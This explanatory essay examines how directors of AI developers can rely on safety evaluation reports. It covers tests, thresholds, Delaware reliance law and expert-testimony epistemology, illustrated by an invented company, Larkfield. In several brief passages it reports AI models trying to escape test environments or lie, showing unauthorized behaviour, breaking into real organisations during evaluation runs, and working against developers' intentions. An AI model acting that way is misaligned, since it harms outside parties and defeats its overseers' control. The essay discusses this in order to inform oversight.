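# How boards of AI developers oversee safety evaluations they cannot perform themselves

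## What a safety evaluation is and how its results reach the board

A safety evaluation is one or more tests of whether an AI model can do or tends to do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run these evaluations before releasing a model. Their directors do not run the tests, and few could, so they rely on the evaluators' findings when they approve the release or decline to stop it.

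Boards in other industries depend on specialists in much the same way. Aircraft makers' directors do not load-test wings, and bank directors do not recount loans. But tests of AI models are much newer, and their scores need considerable interpretation before they can inform a decision to launch. Whether directors can reasonably rely on a report of these tests depends on what the tests can establish and how the results are handled before they reach the board.

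### What the tests measure

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. This effort is called elicitation, and testers do it so that a low score reflects inability rather than weak testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives biological weapons as an example. Domain experts wrote questions on five stages of making such a weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Evaluators put these questions to a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its most powerful settings, to learn what an attacker who got around the refusals could extract. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in use.

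Evaluators test a model's conduct separately from its ability. They give the model a task and some tools in a realistic setting and watch whether it, for example, tries to break out of its closed environment or lies to the user. Conduct alone can hold up a release. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour.

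Testing safeguards means attacking the developer's own defences. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests about biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated attack system built by the company. Anthropic compared the system's results with the outsiders' findings from April to September 2026, aiming for the system to find at least as much as all the outsiders combined. In October, the company reported that, by its own assessment, it had met this goal.

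The capability result matters most to a board because it largely determines what other work the company must do. If OpenAI finds that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it must show before release that the safeguards are sufficient. If the model falls short of that level, OpenAI's internal reviewers may recommend no further action. A capability score that is wrongly low therefore also removes the reason to check the safeguards.

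### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or restrict the model. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same person could do using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for systems that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

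These definitions depend largely on the words "meaningful" and "significantly", which are not numerical. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Both documents are safety frameworks, which are published policies setting out a developer's thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and decision-makers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. The scores cover written commitments, so a company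 may do better or worse in practice.

The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A threshold that a director remembers from the last launch may have changed since then.

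### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. Larkfield, an AI developer, plans to release a model on a Thursday. On the Tuesday before, its directors receive a 40-page report and a one-page summary by the chief executive. The conclusion is that the model falls below the threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon. A competitor has just released a similar model, and the chief executive wants to launch on schedule.

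The conclusion is based on a test of 400 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Larkfield's model answered 58 per cent of them correctly. The company had decided beforehand that a score of 65 per cent would indicate that the model might have crossed the threshold.

### From transcript to boardroom

An evaluation first produces transcripts, which are records of what the model wrote. If Larkfield's evaluators let the model try each question five times, they have 2,000 of them. Scoring marks each transcript right or wrong, which gives the company a figure it can compare with earlier models but leaves out how the model failed. An answer that goes wrong only at the last step of a protocol gets the same mark as nonsense, although it is much more worrying. Transcripts can also show behaviour that nobody was scoring. KTVU reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000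 evaluation runs and determined that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during them.

Next the evaluation team writes a report that supplements the score with an explanation of how the team ran the test, how earlier models did, and which results it distrusts. The team leaves out all but a few transcripts, which it picks as illustrations. The Larkfield report notes on page 31 that the evaluators had nine days for the work and that a better set-up would probably have raised the score.

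Somebody then has to judge whether the result means that the model has reached the threshold. This requires an inference, because the threshold concerns a novice who succeeds in making a weapon, while the test consists of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that its automated evaluations measure "proxies" and that deciding a model has reached a threshold reflects a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It adds that some evaluations can help to rule a threshold out, but that a high score on them does not establish that the model has reached it. That makes sense for Larkfield's test. A model that cannot troubleshoot a protocol on paper is unlikely to guide a beginner through one in the laboratory, but a model that can may still fail to, because the beginner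 has to carry out the procedure. However, a low score helps to rule the threshold out only if the evaluators drew out the model's best performance, and page 31 gives some reason to doubt that they did.

OpenAI made a real judgement of this kind about a model called Astra, on hacking ability instead of biology. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said, on preliminary evidence, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that "we now believe" the model meets the threshold. OpenAI made its uncertainty clear in both statements. But reducing a judgement to "above" or "below" tends to remove how far the result was from the threshold, and with it the difference between 58 per cent and 12.

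Executives then write their own summary, adding a recommendation and the business setting (the launch date, the customers, the competitor). They also have to leave out a lot. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the summary of findings takes about four pages, while the chapter on a single threat, a model working against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, starts on page 17 and runs past page 80. One of the chapter's main claims is that a severe and pervasive fault of this kind, as yet unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". In each of the four claims supporting it, Anthropic rates the fault as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This need not be a mistake, since several independent pieces of evidence can support a firmer conclusion than any one of them does. But a director who reads only the main claim cannot tell how independent the pieces of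 evidence are.

The last step is the briefing. Unlike a document, it lets directors ask questions, but they have perhaps half an hour, and the people answering are usually the executives who want to launch. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) provides that "company leadership" briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases. Anthropic sends its directors the full risk report and the internal criticism of it after the chief executive and a designated safety officer have approved the report. The biology slide in Larkfield's briefing contains only the words "Below novice threshold."

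A board cannot use 2,000 transcripts, so people must condense them, and they have to guess what the directors would want to know. The contents of page 31 can therefore be left out even if everyone in this chain is honest.

### What a board is for

A board oversees a company but leaves its daily management to executives. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, approves the largest decisions, and monitors how the business is doing. Most directors work part time and have a main occupation elsewhere. The members of OpenAI's safety committee, as announced in September 2024, were the head of a university machine learning department, the chief executive of another technology company, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

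Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Directors who bear this responsibility would struggle to repeat the important tests themselves, because they lack the skill, time and access. Repeating the biology test properly requires knowledge of virology and skill in elicitation, and Larkfield's directors have two days. A director with a technical background will ask better questions but still won't have a laboratory or a free month. The test also requires a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. A developer has more reason to restrict access to that version than to any other, and every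 additional person who can use it adds risk.

Even if a board overcame these obstacles, directors who ran the same questions in the same way would mostly reproduce the same errors. To design a better test, they would have to work for weeks with the evaluation team, relying on its tools and guidance, and would then be judging work that was partly their own. A board is useful as a check because it is somewhat independent of management. Directors who became evaluators would lose that independence and would probably still be worse at the job than the staff.

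### Three questions in one briefing

The claim that a model is safe to release combines answers to three questions: what the evaluators measured, what the measurement implies about danger, and how much danger is acceptable. A short briefing can easily blur these answers together, although both companies separate them on paper. Anthropic lists the evidence from evaluations, the assessment of each threat, and the weighing of risks against benefits as separate parts of a risk report. OpenAI distinguishes the estimate of a model's capabilities from the decision to accept the residual risk, which remains once the safeguards are in place.

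At Larkfield, the evaluators measured the share of 400 questions that the model answered correctly after nine days of preparation. Judging the danger, meaning whether a novice with this model would get closer to a weapon than a novice without it, requires knowledge of biology, attackers and the quality of the test. Specialists know more than directors about both the measurement and the danger, so directors have good reason to defer to them on the first and, if the specialists explain their reasoning, largely on the second. But neither an evaluator's skill in testing models nor a chief executive's position gives them special authority to decide how much danger the company may impose on the public.

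Even when a model falls below the company's risk threshold, much of the decision about whether to accept the remaining risk is still open at release, whether or not anyone acknowledges it. A threshold settles that decision only as far as the company has said how much risk it will tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues found all twelve frameworks weak on this point. Thresholds are still useful because the company chooses them before it has a launch date to protect.

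The competitor's release shows why the separation matters. It affects marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to a world that already has a similar one, and so it bears on how much danger is acceptable. It doesn't change what Larkfield's evaluators measured or move the model below a threshold like OpenAI's, which compares the novice's chances with the tools of 2021 rather than with rivals' latest models. OpenAI and Anthropic both put conditions on arguments from marginal risk. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards after a rival has released a dangerously capable model without comparable protection, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, finds that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, discloses the change publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic requires its board to explicitly approve the risk report when such reasoning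 plays a major role.

The caution is sensible, because any company with competitors can make this argument. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discuss an earlier clause that would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They argue that relying on it would have given the company an incentive to call the added risk small even when it was not. If Larkfield's model really is below the threshold, the competitor's release is a commercial reason to hurry but adds nothing to the case for safety. If the chief executive uses it to argue that the model is safe, Larkfield's directors should ask how confident the company is in the 58 per cent.

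## The legal right to rely on a report, and its limits

Larkfield's directors could question the 58 per cent closely, approve the launch, and still turn out to be wrong. Whether they would then owe anyone money depends mainly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, and we can suppose Larkfield is too. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* gives directors generous protection for relying on a report, but it does not protect whatever they decide after reading one.

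### What Section 141(e) covers

The rule protects board and committee members "in the performance of such member's duties", but it does not protect officers when they rely on other people's reports. If Larkfield's chief executive also sits on the board, the rule can cover their vote as a director, but not the one-page summary they wrote as an executive.

Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on any of these sources:

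- the company's own records;
- information, opinions, reports or statements that its officers or employees present to it;
- the same kinds of material from a committee of the board;
- the same kinds of material from "any other person", provided that the director reasonably believes the matter to be within that person's professional or expert competence, and that someone selected the person with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation".

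In Delaware's statute, the conditions about competence and careful selection apply only to outsiders. Both depend on the words "any other person", and the competence in question is "such other person's". Larkfield's evaluators are employees, so the text does not require its directors to show that anyone chose them carefully. By contrast, California's comparable rule, as reproduced in ECHO's *§7231*, says directors may rely on officers or employees whom they believe to be "reliable and competent in the matters presented".

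In practice, the requirements for relying on staff and on outside experts are similar, because reliance on any source must be in good faith. A director who thinks the evaluation team is out of its depth can hardly claim to be relying on it honestly. Open Casebook's teaching note *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023) adds that reliance on records and officers' reports must also be reasonable. The requirements differ mostly in timing. Someone has to check an outside laboratory's credentials before Larkfield relies on it, whereas the board can trust its own staff at first but has to reconsider if it learns of a reason for doubt.

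The law firm Simpson Thacher points out that Delaware's corporation law does not define "good faith". In *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010), Uebler describes directors who deserve protection as acting with "honesty of purpose", but he also expects their reliance to be objectively reasonable, so sincerity alone probably isn't enough to protect a director.

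### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

A public benefit corporation is a Delaware corporation with additional duties. Its directors have the same right to rely on reports, but they need reports on a wider range of subjects. According to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to promote its value for the benefit of stockholders. For them, a danger to the public matters largely because it could cost the company money or put it in breach of the law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company has the wider balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, so a report that covered only lawsuits and bad publicity would omit part of what its directors must weigh.

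Nonprofits usually have no shareholders, and in Delaware they are generally nonstock corporations. Section 141(j) of the Delaware Code applies all of Section 141 to these corporations unless their certificates of incorporation say otherwise, with references to the board meaning the governing body. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit whose board committee oversees safety at OpenAI. Its directors have the protection for relying on reports if the Foundation is a Delaware nonstock corporation and its certificate doesn't change the rule.

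### A report on the wrong question

The best-known limit on the rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called the directors to a meeting on a Saturday without telling most of them why, and spoke for twenty minutes. The board approved the sale after about two hours, though no director, including Van Gorkom, had read the merger agreement.

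When shareholders sued, the directors argued that they had relied on two officers. Van Gorkom had told them that the price was fair, and Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, had said that $55 was "in the range of a fair price", though at the bottom of it. But Romans's figures came from a study of whether a buyer could borrow most of the price and repay the debt from Trans Union's cash flow. He had never valued the company, and he told the board that his studies did not indicate a fair price. No director asked to see the study or asked why he put $55 at the bottom of the range. The directors also didn't discover that Van Gorkom himself had proposed the $55 to Pritzker, based on similar debt calculations.

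The court held that neither officer had given the board a "report" under Section 141(e). Van Gorkom's account lacked substance because he had not seen the document he was describing, and Romans's remarks were irrelevant to the company's value. The court said a report must at least be pertinent to the matter before the board and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Directors may rely on an officer's opinion if the officer reached it on a sound basis. Trans Union's directors had a duty to ask questions because they had so little notice, so tight a deadline and no documents. A few questions would have revealed how little information they had. The court found them grossly negligent, which is the level of carelessness that breaches a director's duty of care in Delaware. Two of the five justices dissented.

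These requirements largely answer the question about employees. Section 141(e) has no express test of competence for people inside the company, but their reports still need a sound basis and must bear on the decision. The version the court applied in 1985 was narrower than today's, listing officers, accountants, appraisers and the company's books and records as sources. A safety evaluation by ordinary employees fits the present wording much more easily.

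The court said a board does not always need an outside valuation, because insiders who know the business are often better placed to gather the information. It also said directors don't have to read every contract word for word, as long as evidence from the time shows they knew what they were doing. By analogy, Delaware law doesn't require Larkfield to hire an outside evaluator before each launch.

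Larkfield's directors are better off than Trans Union's, since they have a 40-page report and two days to read it. They could easily lose this advantage by reading only the summary and the slide with the words "Below novice threshold". They would then be relying on an officer's conclusion without knowing its basis, under a deadline that their own company set. Having technically qualified directors wouldn't fix this. Trans Union's outside directors included four chief executives and a former business school dean, and the court gave their experience no weight because they had not used it to ask any questions.

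### Six ways to defeat reliance on an expert

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) showed how hard it is to sue directors who have taken advice. The case arose from Disney's decision to hire Michael Ovitz as its president on a five-year contract. Ovitz left after about fourteen months with a package that the suing shareholders valued at more than $140 million. According to their complaint, the board had taken advice from Graef Crystal, an expert on executive pay. Crystal later said that nobody had worked out what an early departure would cost, and that he wished someone had.

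The court agreed that the cost was material and that the board could have obtained it. It still upheld the dismissal of the complaint, but allowed the shareholders to file a better one. The law presumes that directors relied on their expert in good faith, and the expert's later regret does not rebut that presumption. To rebut it, a complaint must allege specific facts that, if proved, would show one of six things the court listed. The court introduced the list with "for example", so there may be others. A plaintiff whose complaint meets this standard avoids dismissal but must still prove the case.

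Crystal was an outside adviser. If Larkfield's evaluators count as experts of the same kind, the six possibilities look like this:

1. The directors did not in fact rely on the expert. This would fit a director who decided to launch on the day the competitor did and never opened the report. Minutes with no trace of a discussion would help the plaintiff.
2. Their reliance was not in good faith. Suppose an evaluator had told a director privately that the test was worthless, and the director voted for the launch and cited the test as the reason.
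3. They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence. Larkfield's evaluators know how to test models. If none of them has a background in biology, a director who knows this has little reason to think they can judge what a novice would manage in a laboratory.
4. The company selected the expert without reasonable care, and the directors were to blame for that. Since the evaluators are employees, this hardly applies. It would matter if the board had hired an outside laboratory because no other would promise a result by Thursday. If the chief executive alone had made the choice, the plaintiff would still have to trace the fault to the directors.
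5. The directors overlooked something material and reasonably available that was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. Here the plaintiff would point to page 31. The model was only 28 correct answers short of the company's line, and the evaluators had written that a better set-up would probably have raised the score. Any careful reader would ask by how much.
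6. The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud. Waste means an exchange so one-sided that no business person of sound judgment could think the company got adequate value. A launch that brings in paying customers is unlikely to qualify, even if it endangers the public.

Page 31 gives a plaintiff the best chance, though still not a good one. The cost of Ovitz's departure was also material and available, and the first complaint failed anyway. Larkfield's directors would probably be no safer if they had never received the page, because directors must consider the material information reasonably available to them, and a report that their own staff has finished is readily available.

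The Disney shareholders used their right to inspect company records, the Delaware Court of Chancery recounts, and filed a new complaint. They now alleged that the board's pay committee had received no presentation, spreadsheet or written analysis from any expert, according to Case Briefs Co's *In Re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*. This was the first kind of allegation on the list, that there had been nothing to rely on. In May 2003 the lower court refused to dismiss the case and called for a full factual record, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors won on every count after the trial, Potter Anderson (2006) reports. But they had spent years defending their decision, and a one-page written calculation might have protected it.

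### Does the report answer the board's question?

A director defending the approval of Larkfield's launch might argue as follows:

1. The evaluators are competent.
2. Their report deals with matters within their competence.
3. The report answers the question that the board has to decide.
4. Therefore the law protects directors who approve the launch in reliance on the report.

The first two premises may well be true, at least for the measurement. The third is much weaker. The evaluators concluded that the model falls below the threshold, but the board has to decide whether to accept the remaining danger, and evaluators have no special authority on that question. Similarly, Romans did competent preliminary work on a question in his own field, but it did not give Trans Union's board a valuation of the company.

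The comparison is somewhat unfair to Larkfield. The court in *Van Gorkom* required only that a report be pertinent to the decision, not that it settle the decision. A model's capabilities are plainly pertinent to whether to release it, so the directors can probably rely on the report for its findings. For the rest of the decision, they need a different protection, the business judgment rule.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff overcomes this presumption, judges do not "measure, weigh or quantify directors' judgments", as the Delaware Supreme Court put it in *Brehm*. This strong protection covers the kind of weighing that the evaluators cannot do. But in *Van Gorkom* the same court quoted an earlier ruling that the rule depends on informed directors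 having in fact made a judgment. If Larkfield's board accepts the words on the slide without further consideration, it has arguably made no judgment about risk.

The director could fairly reply that the board may have made that judgment earlier, when it adopted the threshold. If Larkfield's directors had approved a policy that allowed the release of any model below the threshold, and had understood what the threshold meant, the evaluators' finding would answer the only remaining question, and the third premise would be close to true. This reply is strongest for a score of 12 per cent. At 58 per cent, with a warning that the true figure is probably higher, the directors have to decide how much doubt about the finding they will accept, and their earlier vote on the threshold is unlikely to have covered that.

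The directors could easily remedy this by spending part of the briefing on what harm remains possible, why they think the benefits justify it, and how much their answer depends on the score. The minutes would then record the directors' own decision.

### Evaluations that an AI system runs or grades

Suppose an AI system, and no human, graded Larkfield's 2,000 transcripts. Section 141(e) covers statements by officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and on an ordinary reading an AI system is none of these. "Person" seems to mean more than a human being, because another part of the section requires each director to be a "natural person", and "natural" would be redundant if every person were human. The wider meaning includes companies. Extending it to software would be a much bigger step and would fit badly with the rest of the clause, which is about professional competence.

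The directors might instead argue that the stored grades are "records of the corporation", a category with no test of competence. A court might reasonably hesitate to accept this, because if saving a file were enough, a company could avoid the conditions on relying on outside experts by saving their reports too.

The better legal argument is that the directors are relying on people. An evaluator who uses an AI grader and presents the results in her own report has made a statement as an employee, much as an engineer does when reporting results from simulation software. The directors rely on her, including her opinion that the grader works. If Larkfield buys the grading from another company, that company is legally a person, and Larkfield can select it with care.

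Whether directors can rely on the evaluator's opinion then depends on whether it has a sound basis. If a biologist regraded 100 of the transcripts by hand, and the report states how often she disagreed with the AI system, the directors have something to rely on. If the grader is a copy of the model under test and nobody checked its work, they have very little. Directors can ask how the grading was checked without understanding how the grader works.

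In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera makes a similar argument about companies that use AI to monitor their own legal compliance. He says directors don't need to understand how these systems work internally, and he accepts that some error is inevitable, but they must make a good-faith effort to have the systems validated and supervised. A board that delegates everything to an AI system and never reconsiders "may find that formal reliance offers little protection". A court may disagree, but his argument seems at least as convincing for safety evaluations, where the grader's mistakes could determine whether a company examines its safeguards at all.

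### Not having to pay, and having acted well

*Van Gorkom* alarmed company directors. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, it is the only case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for breaching the duty of care, and the price of directors' liability insurance soared after it. Delaware's legislature responded with Section 102(b)(7), which allows a company to put an exculpation clause in its certificate of incorporation. Such clauses, now standard, free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. They do not cover disloyalty, intentional misconduct or acts that were not in good faith, so directors can still be liable for a bad-faith failure of the oversight duty. According to the casebook, a Delaware court would be unlikely to impose liability on the facts of *Van Gorkom* today, even without such a clause.

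If Larkfield has an exculpation clause and its directors approve the launch after glancing at the slide, a court could find them grossly negligent and they would still owe no damages. The clause would give much less protection to a director who read page 31, concluded that the model was dangerous, and voted for the launch anyway.

Section 141(e) matters less than its wording suggests. Uebler found that the Court of Chancery had confined it to disinterested directors in cases about care, where an exculpation clause already removes damages. He objected that the statute contains no such limit, and thought that directors with a personal interest in a deal should not be liable for an expert's mistakes if they honestly relied on the expert. He accepted as legitimate the worry that the law would then protect people who had profited from an unfair transaction. For a decision about a model's safety,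 the rule seldom determines whether directors pay damages. It still bears on whether they breached their duty, and a record of honest reliance is evidence of the good faith that the exculpation clause requires.

Neither protection implies that the directors did a good job. Lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is how directors ought to behave, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterwards. Open Casebook explains that the standard of review is always more forgiving. In *Brehm*, the Delaware Supreme Court thought the Disney boards' handling of Ovitz, as the complaint described it, had been "casual, if not sloppy and perfunctory". But it said that the ideals of good corporate governance, though highly desirable, do not define standards of liability.

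Lawyers often advise directors to do more than the law requires. In guidance on transactions where directors have a conflict of interest, the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025) advises boards to make sure they have received and reviewed all material information and, where appropriate, to consult competent outside experts. That would be sensible for Larkfield too, even though its directors would probably not be held liable for doing less. These lawsuits are also about what directors owe to the company and its shareholders, so a ruling that Larkfield's directors were not liable would not be evidence that the model was safe.

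### The stricter rule for a share prospectus

Federal law demands more of directors when their company sells shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement, which contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the directors, and anyone else who signed the statement, if it was materially false or misleading when it took effect. Directors have a defence if they can prove that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true.

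The rule is lighter for parts of the statement that a named expert has prepared or certified, such as audited accounts. Directors need only show that they did not believe the expert was wrong and had no reasonable ground to believe so. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a case in which the two sides produced well over 100 pages of conflicting expert testimony on whether a company had recorded its revenue properly. The court called it "absurd" to suggest that defendants who were not accountants could have known of the auditors' mistakes. Under the ruling, only the auditor could be liable for them.

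| | Delaware law on approving a release | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What directors answer for | How they reached the decision | Whether the registration statement was materially false or misleading |
| Who has to prove the point | The plaintiff, against a presumption in the directors' favour | The director, who must establish the defence |
| Relying on employees | Good faith, and a report with a sound basis | A reasonable investigation |
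| Relying on an outside evaluator | Also a reasonable belief in the evaluator's competence, and careful selection | A reasonable investigation, unless the statement names the evaluator as an expert for that part |
| Effect of an exculpation clause | Removes damages for carelessness | None |

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. The statement did not take effect on filing, so the company could not yet sell the shares. Section 11 applies only once the statement takes effect. From then on, Anthropic's directors would be answerable for any material claim in it about how the company's models performed in safety evaluations. The company's own evaluators would not normally count as experts under Section 11. An outside evaluator would count only if the statement named them, with their written consent, as having prepared or certified the part containing the claim.

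Suppose Larkfield went public and told investors in the prospectus that its model falls below the novice threshold. The directors could rely in good faith on their employees' report when approving the launch. But to defend the statement in the prospectus, they would have to show that they had investigated it, which would surely include reading page 31 and asking the evaluators how much higher the score might have been. If an outside laboratory had certified the finding as a named expert, the directors could generally have relied on it without investigating. Once they had read a warning like the one on page 31, however, they would have had a reason to doubt the finding and might have lost that protection.

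## How far a director who cannot check a report should believe it

Directors can meet the legal test for relying on a report and still believe something false. Larkfield's directors have to decide how confident to be that the model falls below the novice threshold, although they can't check the test themselves. Philosophers who study expert testimony have worked on this problem for decades. Their work, combined with some simple probability, helps a director estimate roughly how far a report should change her mind and decide which parts to question its writers about.

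### Belief that rests on other people's evidence

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, provided they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. At Larkfield, a director would be relying on the head of evaluations in this way to believe that the model is below the threshold. The director may know that the head of evaluations has run such tests for years and took this one seriously. These are reasons to trust her, but they don't strengthen the case that the model is below the threshold. Hardwig concluded that a chain of people relying on one another's word is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

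He thought it was worse to insist on thinking everything through for oneself. People who do this end up with crude and untested beliefs, because there is far more relevant evidence than anyone can master. A patient shouldn't read up a little on his illness and then diagnose himself. By the same reasoning, a Larkfield director shouldn't spend an evening on virology and then decide for herself what a novice could manage in a laboratory.

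Hardwig argued that laypeople can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is any good, so laypeople may have to give up an objection that still seems right to them. Their questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and if they check one expert by asking another, they are still relying on experts. The main exception he allowed was when laypeople have reason to distrust the expert personally, for instance because the expert has a stake in the outcome, won't admit a mistake, or is giving way to pressure. He thought such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can detect bias by testing the argument directly.

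Safety evaluations fit this account imperfectly. Hardwig expected experts to be right more often than other people when a question needs sustained inquiry and such inquiry can settle it. Inquiry can certainly establish a model's score, but it is much less clear that it can yet establish what a novice would achieve with the model's help. There may therefore be nobody in the chain with good evidence for the conclusion "Below novice threshold", even if the person at the end of it has good evidence for the score.

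The evidence is also likely to be spread over several people. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the group knows it. At Larkfield, a biologist may have written the questions while engineers built the test set-up and someone else checked the grading. A director who trusts one impressive person on that team still needs reason to trust the others' work. She also needs some reason to think that the parts fit together, for example that the biologist has seen how the grader treats a nearly correct answer.

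### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had left laypeople with too little basis for judging experts. Someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own to think the expert's are good. Goldman considered a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and listed five things the novice could look at: the arguments the experts offer, whether other experts agree, how third parties rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Larkfield's board is worse off than this novice in one way, because it has heard from only one side.

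Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't judge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric. Larkfield's directors can't judge, for example, whether the 400 questions cover the steps at which novices usually fail. They can judge whether the evaluators had nine days and whether the company set its threshold at 65 per cent, and they can see without any biology that both facts matter. Goldman adds that a layperson can learn from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything her rival says and he never rebuts her, she probably knows more than he does, even if the audience can't follow the rebuttals. Board briefings seldom include a rival expert, but Larkfield's directors could ask a member of the evaluation team to argue for ten minutes that the model is above the threshold.

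A director can easily overrate agreement among experts. A guru's followers who believe whatever he believes add nothing to his credibility, however many they are. Similarly, if Larkfield's chief executive, safety officer and head of evaluations all tell the board that the model is below the threshold, but all three formed that view by reading the same score, the board has only one piece of evidence.

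Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners themselves regard as fundamental. Credentials work well enough as evidence of expertise in virology. But elicitation, the skill of drawing out a model's best performance, is much younger, and few people have a long enough record in it to certify anyone else. A doctorate in biology is weak evidence of that skill.

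Interests are often the easiest of the five to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could be due to something other than bias, if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Everyone at the Larkfield briefing works for the company that wants to launch, so the board can use interests to decide which statements to believe, but not whom to believe. The evaluators' warning on page 31 went against their employer's interest, so it deserves more trust than the slide.

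Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise. Safety evaluators can rarely check their conclusions so clearly. If they conclude that a model can't help a novice make a weapon and no attack follows, they may have been right, or nobody may have tried.

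Evaluation teams do make smaller claims that outsiders can check within months. Suppose Larkfield's team reported a score of 40 per cent for the previous model, and outside researchers with better tools soon got it to score 55 per cent. The directors would then have some idea of how much to add to this year's figure.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic than he is and doubts that laypeople who face conflicting experts can reliably reach a better justified judgement. That may well be true of a juror who hears two unfamiliar experts for an afternoon. A board is in a better position because it deals with the same evaluators launch after launch and can demand documents from them. Hardwig advised suspending belief, if possible, when experts are divided, and a board can also do something close to that by postponing the release.

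### What a clean report does to the odds

A report is clean if it puts the model below the threshold. How much a clean report should reassure a director depends on how likely the model was, before the test, to have a dangerous ability, how often the test misses such an ability (the miss rate), and how often it raises a false alarm about a model without one. The numbers that follow are assumptions, and no one has measured them for a real test of this kind.

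Suppose that 10 per cent of models like Larkfield's have the dangerous ability, that the test misses it 20 per cent of the time, and that it raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test misses 20 of the dangerous ones and correctly clears 810 of the safe ones. The board would see 830 clean reports, and 20 of them, or 2.4 per cent, would be wrong. A clean report has therefore cut the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 2.4. (This is the chance that the model has the ability. The chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe is lower.)

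| What the board has | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
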